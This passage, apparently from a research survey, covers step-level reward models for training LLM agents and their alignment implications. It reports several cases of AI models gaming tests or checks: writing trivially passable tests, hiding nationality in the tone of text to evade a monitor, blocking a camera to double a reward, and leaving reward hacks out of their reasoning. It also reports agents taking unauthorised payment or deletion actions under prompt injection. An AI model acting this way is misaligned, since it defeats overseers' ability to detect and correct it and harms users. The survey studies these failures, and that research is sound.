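| RLOO, outcome reward only | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

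iStar clearly beats outcome rewards alone, but its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs. The lead on Sokoban is more convincing, and that is also the task in which a single push can be irreversible.

Liu and colleagues also report gains of "14%" and "48%" in social role-play, where another model grades the conversation. The scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2 and 7 percent.

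The agent's performance depends on how the step and outcome rewards are combined. In single runs on WebShop, computing a separate advantage for each reward gave 89.1 percent, while adding the rewards together before computing advantages gave 81.3. Rewarding tokens instead of whole steps gave 82.0.

### Comparing branches of a tree

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma et al., 2025) assigns credit to steps using only outcome rewards. Its method, Tree-GRPO, runs a few complete attempts at a task, then starts new continuations from random steps in each. Branches share their early steps, so six attempts take about as much computation as four independent ones. Each attempt's advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with the other branches of its tree and one with all attempts at the task.

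Ji and colleagues prove that the comparison within a tree resembles step-level DPO. Suppose that continuations from a branching point either win or lose, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Both methods then change the policy in the direction

∇ log p − ∇ log(1 − p),

which makes winning continuations more likely and losing ones less likely. Only the weight on this direction differs. It is p(1 − p) for the tree and σ(β log(1 − p) − β log p) for DPO. With β = 1, the DPO weight is simply 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the weights are 0.25 and 0.5, but at p = 0.05 they are 0.05 and 0.95. The two methods are therefore equivalent in direction, but the tree learns little from states where the agent nearly always fails. As in the pairs of Xiong and colleagues, the things compared are whole continuations rather than single actions.

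A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with Tree-GRPO correctly answered 36.8 percent of questions that need several searches, compared with 31.8 percent for ordinary GRPO on the same budget. With four times that budget, GRPO reached only 33.9 percent. Part of the gain comes from having more attempts, since using the tree's attempts without comparing branches gave 33.8 percent. When each tree had only three attempts, training solely on comparisons between branches of the same tree collapsed.

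### Grading clicks that nobody makes

Trying several actions from the middle of an attempt is harmless with a search engine but not on a booking site. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains computer-use agents, which work from screenshots, without executing the alternative actions. In each of ten rounds, the current agent first works through 256 tasks on live websites to collect states. It then proposes several actions for each state. A PRM receives the task, the history and the screenshot with the click target marked, and labels each action as good or bad. GRPO then compares the actions proposed for the same state to update the agent.

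The table shows success rates in percent for a 4-billion-parameter agent on three sets of live web tasks. The rule-based version rewards actions that match those in the agent's own successful attempts.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Imitating its own successes | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Rule-based step rewards | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
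| PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |

Better judgement of individual clicks explains only a small part of the WebVoyager gain. When He and colleagues limited both the PRMs and the rules to states from successful attempts, the PRM versions reached 36.6 and 36.8 percent, about 2 points above the rules. Most of the rest probably comes from also learning from failed attempts, which the rules can't use because those attempts provide no correct action to match.

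Both PRMs in that test were general models given a grading prompt. One was GPT-5-mini and the other was a model as small as the agent. The small model approved over 70 percent of actions and GPT-5-mini about half, yet the agents trained on their scores ended up equally good. Comparing actions within one state removes the effect of a judge's general leniency. Training also averages over many judgements, so it tolerates a noisy PRM better than best-of-N does, according to He and colleagues. This holds for random errors, but if the PRM always overrates the "Secure this price" button, the agent will learn to click it.

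### How a policy exploits summed scores

Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of an attempt. If every step gets a positive score, an agent can earn more by taking extra steps than by finishing the task. Suppose a PRM gives 0.8 to each step on the hotel site after the filter is on, and the outcome reward is 1 for a suitable booking. An agent that books a room in five steps collects 5 × 0.8 + 1 = 5.0. An agent that opens and closes hotel pages for ten steps and books nothing collects 10 × 0.8 = 8.0. This can happen even when every score is correct, since the chance of success may well be 0.8 on each of those pages.

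Negative step scores encourage the agent to stop early. If the developer subtracts 1 from every score, a step that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the agent can avoid losing more reward by stopping. This is a particular problem for PRMs trained on pairs of steps from the same state. Their training loss doesn't determine c(s), the constant added to every score in state s, so it also doesn't determine whether an extra step gains or loses reward.

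*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can encourage agents to make longer attempts and delay finishing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge received process rewards based on how well its critiques matched human ones. The judge learned to repeat the same critique many times, which made its responses very long, and the process reward rose as the outcome reward fell.

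In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that simply combining process and outcome rewards made training search agents unstable. They give each step before the final answer the reward r_p + r_o − 1, where r_p is its process score between 0 and 1 and r_o is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the hotel example, each step of the failed attempt would get −0.2, so the agent would no longer gain reward by wandering without booking. But each step of a successful attempt still gets +0.8, so a ten-step success gets more total reward than a five-step one.

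### Rewarding changes in potential

*Potential-based shaping* removes the incentive to add steps. It assigns each state a potential Φ(s), such as a PRM's estimate of the chance of success, and rewards a step for the change:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards over an attempt of T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

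The intermediate potentials cancel, making this a telescoping sum. If every final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. If the starting page in the hotel example has a potential of 0.3, shaping contributes −0.3 to both attempts. Adding the outcome reward gives a total of 0.7 for the five-step booking and −0.3 for the ten-step failure.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward never changes which policies are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement of this result by noting that single steps in a loop can still earn positive rewards, although no policy can raise its total by looping. The potential doesn't have to be accurate for the result to hold, but a bad one can slow learning.

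*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the condition on final states as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length. Without it, the hotel agent could stop on a promising page, keep the page's potential of 0.8, and earn 0.5 for booking nothing.

The guarantee also weakens in the algorithms developers use to train language models. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes while the policy trains, as it would if the PRM kept learning. *TACO* (2026), which uses a change in potential to train tool-using agents, cites the theorem to justify the form of its reward but does not treat it as a guarantee, because GRPO rescales the rewards. GRPO also cancels the shaping if it compares only the total rewards of attempts from the same starting state, because shaping adds the same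 total to each attempt and subtracting the average removes it. To have any effect, shaping has to enter the advantages of individual steps.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) claimed in the first version of the iStar paper, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, that iStar's step rewards were potential-based and did not change which policies are best. The main text of the published version drops this claim. The proof assumed a perfectly trained PRM and concerned the sum of step rewards over an attempt, but iStar normalises each step's reward and never sums the rewards.

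Choudhury tried something close to shaping. He trained the PRM on an equal mix of its usual target and the advantage under an existing policy that succeeded 65 percent of the time. That advantage equals the reward plus the change in the existing policy's value, so it is a shaped reward with that value as the potential. With only 10,000 attempts to learn from, the unshaped agent dropped from 64 to 32 percent success before recovering, while the shaped agent rose steadily to 82 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the shaped agent, because the existing policy's values came from 70,000 further attempts.

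### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep the PRM's scores but replace the sum with the minimum. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. The code needs only one change, which is to multiply each step's score r_i by the weight

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T),

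where T is a small constant, 0.1 in the experiments. If four steps score 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, the third gets more than 99 percent of the weight, and the weighted scores add up to 0.10. Ten steps at 0.8 are now worth the same as five.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on mathematics, with a PRM trained on PRM800K and a 7-billion-parameter model. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 steps because the PRM gave planning steps high scores and the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum step score, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3 percent, close to the 48.3 percent from training on correct answers alone. It also matched that method's accuracy on MATH in about 30 percent as many training steps.

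Even so, every run that relied only on the PRM ended in reward hacking, at around training step 270 in the run the paper describes. The model began to answer "Thank you" or nothing at all, because the PRM's score for each step didn't depend on whether anything followed it. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3 percent. Most of that gain came from about nine more correct answers on one small competition set, although combining PRM scores with correct answers also worked best for the two other models trained.

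It is unclear how well the minimum step score would suit agents. It would suit irreversible actions, because one mistaken click on "Book now" would set the score of the whole attempt, however sensible the other clicks were. But it would also penalise an agent that opens the wrong page, notices and goes back, because the wrong click would still be the lowest-scoring step.

### DeepSeek's objections

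The best-known case against training on step scores comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts to train a reasoning model and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes resources and complicates the process. The team found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper adds that this failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

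The first objection is weak for agents because their steps are the actions they send to the environment. In one version of Cheng and colleagues' training, the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, but an agent can't merge ten clicks into one.

The second objection is now weaker, because iStar needs only preferences between whole attempts and PRO-CUA worked with a small general model as the judge. But accurate labels are still hard to get, as the audits of web data found, and these methods work partly because they need only rough comparisons.

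The third objection still holds, since Choudhury's agent exploited its PRM within a few hundred training steps, and PURE only delayed the problem unless Cheng and colleagues added real answers. iStar stayed stable in its experiments, but it constantly retrains its PRM and keeps the outcome reward in every update. Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid this extra complexity, though Liu and colleagues report that it adds little computation because running the agent takes most of the time.

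A newer objection is that agents may not need a separate PRM to get step credit. Tree-GRPO and GiGPO derive it from outcomes that a program can check, so the agent has no learned score to exploit. However, Tree-GRPO has to restart from intermediate steps, and *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes GiGPO as dependent on states that recur.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) trains web-search agents on questions that each come with about five short pieces of evidence collected by a stronger model. After a failed attempt, a copy of the agent with this evidence in its prompt computes the probability of each step the agent took. If the copy gives a step twice the probability the agent did, the penalty for that step is halved. If the copy gives it a lower probability, the penalty grows, up to a limit. The outcome still determines whether steps are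 rewarded or penalized, so a failed attempt can't earn a reward even if the copy gives its steps a high probability.

After 100 training steps, this method matched or beat GRPO trained for 200, with about 5 percent more computation per step. Training the agent to directly copy the model that had the evidence in its prompt did worse than GRPO. That model needed only 3.5 turns per question instead of 17.7, and an agent that copied it stopped searching too soon.

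The results of 2025 and 2026 therefore support step credit more firmly than PRMs. Most of the agents had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and trained on simulated shops, games and search questions, so DeepSeek's conclusion about large-scale training has not been tested directly with agents. A separate PRM has one clear advantage on live websites. Tree-GRPO and GiGPO can learn that "Book now" is a mistake only after some attempt has clicked it, while PRO-CUA's judge can mark the click as bad when the agent proposes it. But PRO-CUA still has to let the agent act on live sites to collect its states, and the agent may click the button then.

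## What step scores do and do not do for alignment

Some AI safety researchers see a wider advantage in judging an agent's steps rather than its results. Rewarding an agent only for results encourages it to use any method that produces good-looking results, including methods its users would forbid. If people instead reward the steps they endorse, a forbidden step gets no reward even when it works.

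Uesato and colleagues argued in 2022 that an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately instead, the assistant can still influence them, but training doesn't favour an action for raising later ratings, because those ratings don't count towards it.

### Right answers from wrong steps

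Their experiment tested a small part of this on grade-school math. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in two main ways. The outcome version generated 96 solutions to each problem and was trained on those with the correct final answer, regardless of their steps. The process version was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model for wrong steps.

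| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer (%) | Right answer with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Solutions that an ORM scored highest | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

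With majority voting, the two kinds of training produced nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the outcome version made far more reasoning errors. One of its solutions reaches the correct answer of 12 face masks for two days after stating that there are "2 days in a day". The error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 percent if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 percent if one rater was enough.

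The PRM itself contributed little. When both reward models chose among the same model's solutions, the PRM's choices had a reasoning error rate only 0.9 points lower than the ORM's, or about two solutions in 200. Training on the solutions that an ORM preferred also removed most of the reasoning errors, without any step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions matched people's step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that the ORM finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer.

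How much step labels add to outcome labels probably depends on the subject. A wrong step in mathematics rarely leads to the right answer, so outcome labels also teach a model to recognise correct steps. Uesato and colleagues expect a larger difference between the two kinds of label in other areas, where bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result.

### Endorsed steps and successful steps

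Suppose the hotel agent has found a refundable room for 140 dollars, and the user has told it to ask before spending any money. It can pay with the stored card at once or ask first. Paying at once leads to a suitable booking in 95 percent of rollouts, while asking first does so in only 80 percent, because the room sometimes sells out before the user replies. If the final check tests only whether the booking is suitable, paying is labeled as chosen and asking as rejected, and running more rollouts only makes these labels more certain.

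A PRM trained on these labels scores single steps, but its scores still measure outcomes. The same is true of a PRM trained on temporal-difference labels, and of iStar's step rewards when the preferences between attempts come from task success. Marking down a payment that works but isn't permitted requires a judgment of the payment itself. That judgment could come from a person who reviews the step, a rule against unconfirmed payments, or a language model that applies a stated norm.

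A developer could also add the rule to the final check, so that every attempt with an unconfirmed payment fails. Rollouts would then give the payment a value of 0. This works if someone has thought of the rule and the record of the attempt shows when it is broken. An ORM could apply norms to a complete attempt in the same way. So for this argument, what the label measures matters more than whether it applies to a step or a whole attempt, although only a step score can stop the payment in time.

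PRMs trained on demonstrations are somewhere in between. The annotators presumably avoided actions they thought were forbidden, but the data pair their actions with alternatives that are mostly unhelpful rather than forbidden, so a PRM learns little from them about permission. Web-Shepherd's checklist could even score the unauthorised payment higher than asking for permission. Paying completes the last of the four items and gives a score of 1, while asking leaves that item in progress and gives at most 0.875.

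### Rewarding approval without later rewards

Endorsing individual steps gives less protection if training then adds up the rewards across an attempt. Suppose the hotel agent turns off the user's payment alerts, which looks like harmless tidying, and several steps later pays without asking. The user doesn't notice the charge and rates the attempt highly. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes part of that reward back to the step that turned off the alerts.

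Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, the person or model that judges the agent. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Turning off the alerts would earn only whatever approval the overseer gave that step.

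PRO-CUA's training already has much the same form, since it doesn't pass reward from later steps back to earlier ones. Choudhury's training does too, but his PRM's scores come from outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks designed to encourage reward hacking. Both methods used the same per-step rewards.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for a program that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

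In the second task, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it in only 70 percent of cases. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it wrote favourably about a Welsh applicant but doubtfully about an English applicant with the same facts. The MONA model scored about as well as an honest model could, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

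The third task was a grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both boxes into the hole for double the reward. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the approval was very noisy, the agent had to consider more future rewards to complete the task at all.

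For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring the rewriting step with a rollout instead of the overseer's approval. A frozen model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result became the step's score. The training still ignored all later rewards, but the hidden signals came back. The frozen model couldn't learn a code, but a gloomy description still made it more likely to reject the application. A PRM that predicts success from rollouts could reward the same trick, so optimising one step at a time doesn't make such a PRM safe.

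For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues recommend that overseers predict how useful an action will be without seeing its outcome. This approach can still fail if the predictor cares only about the result. Traders in a prediction market, for instance, might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward, and never mention that the method is forbidden.

### What MONA costs and leaves unsolved

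MONA gives up some performance by design, because the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. On the measured reward, MONA will almost always do worse than ordinary training. It did better on true quality in the programming task because the measured reward was faulty there. If the final check is reliable, MONA might give up performance for no benefit.

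In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, where developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. They meant it for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, so the results don't show how much performance a web agent would lose by using MONA over 20 clicks.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. If the overseer wrongly approves of paying with the stored card, the agent will learn to do it. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. A single click is small enough, but a click on "Book now" can cause all the harm by itself.

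### Scoring actions and scoring reasoning

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter take the agent's written reasons as input along with its action, so an agent trained on their scores also learns which reasons score well. Suppose the hotel agent writes that the user wanted to be asked but that paying now is quicker, and then clicks to pay. Another time, it writes only that it is completing the booking, and makes the same click. The PRM is likely to give the first version a lower score. Training could then teach the agent to leave out the admission while still making the payment, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would lose the warning.

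Google saw something similar by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

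If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that it had improved a lot.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about as frequent throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. Whether the penalty also caused the extra hacking is less clear, because hacking can increase during training anyway. The run was small and not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

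The loan experiment also produced hidden reasoning, but the monitor's penalty may not have been the cause. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it. The model still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it through tone instead, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

A simple precaution for agents is to show the PRM the state and the action, but not the agent's reasons. Training still changes how the agent reasons, but an honest admission in its reasoning no longer lowers the score. The PRM loses some useful information, such as why the agent wants to open a particular page. This separation is harder in mathematics, because the PRM scores the written steps themselves.

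### Tests on unsafe steps

Few tests seem to check whether agent PRMs catch unsafe or unauthorised steps. WebPRMBench and ToolPRMBench label which action is right for the task, not whether the agent is allowed to take it. The closest test is the safety part of *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which has 182 pairs of steps. In 100 of them, a web page shows a pop-up designed to lure the agent into an unsafe action. The other 82 involve dangerous actions in physical settings. The judges were general models that accept images rather than trained PRMs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which they chose the better step; guessing would give 50%.

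| Judge | Planning | Safety, web pop-ups | Safety, physical settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 17.5 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.6 | 23.5 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.2 | 15.0 | 29.9 |
| Phi-3.5-vision (a small open model) | 47.8 | 49.0 | 54.9 |

Three judges that were good at planning chose the unsafe action in most of the pop-up pairs. Using any of them to pick an agent's next step would have made the pop-ups more effective. Men and colleagues kept pairs that smaller models found fairly hard, which lowers the scores, but they filtered the planning pairs the same way. The results show that a judge can be good at recognising useful steps and bad at recognising unsafe ones, although the models date from 2024 and current ones may perform differently.

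There is more evidence on *guard models*, which decide whether an action is safe rather than which action is most useful. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) labels individual tool calls as safe, controversial or unsafe. One part of its test has 1,220 calls from agents exposed to *prompt injection*, in which text from a website or tool contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls, but its 55.7 percent accuracy implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. The paper's own guard caught 89.5 percent of the unsafe calls and flagged about 64 safe ones.

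In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a guard on data that closely resemble step-level preference pairs. They generate an attempt with one unsafe action, keep everything before that action, and write two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it notices the risk and completes the task another way. For the hotel agent, the unsafe action would be paying with the stored card, and the safe alternatives would be stopping or asking the user. The data also include unrelated harmless attempts that use the same tools, so the guard can't just learn that payment is always unsafe.

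The resulting model has 4 billion parameters. On the prompt-injection calls from Mou and colleagues' test, its accuracy was 95.7 percent, compared with 93.9 percent for GPT-5.4. On another part of that test, based on harmful user requests, its accuracy was 73.8 percent, hardly more than the 72.1 percent of the model it started from. As a guard for a working agent, it reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77 percent, but it also lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 2.8 points.

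These results suggest that pairs can teach a model to recognise unsafe actions if the rejected action is unsafe rather than merely unhelpful. A developer could use such a model as a guard to remove unsafe candidates before a PRM ranks the rest. But if the PRM scores unauthorised payments highly, generating more candidates makes it more likely that one the guard missed will rank first. Suppose the guard catches 90 percent of unsafe actions and all five candidates are different ways of paying without permission. If the guard's errors are independent, at least one candidate gets past it 41 percent of the time.

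Neither kind of model can tell whether the user has authorized a step if its input doesn't include that information. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that it is usually missing from the text a model reads. The click that pays for the room looks the same whether or not the user has approved the payment. The paper describes a model trained to resist attacks that deleted a user's account when a retrieved text presented the deletion as part of a routine test. It complied with such attacks 78 percent of the time, while the original model refused. The paper recommends enforcing permissions outside the model and giving the agent only the access its task requires. The hotel agent could then search and fill in forms freely, but it couldn't use the stored card until the user confirmed the payment.
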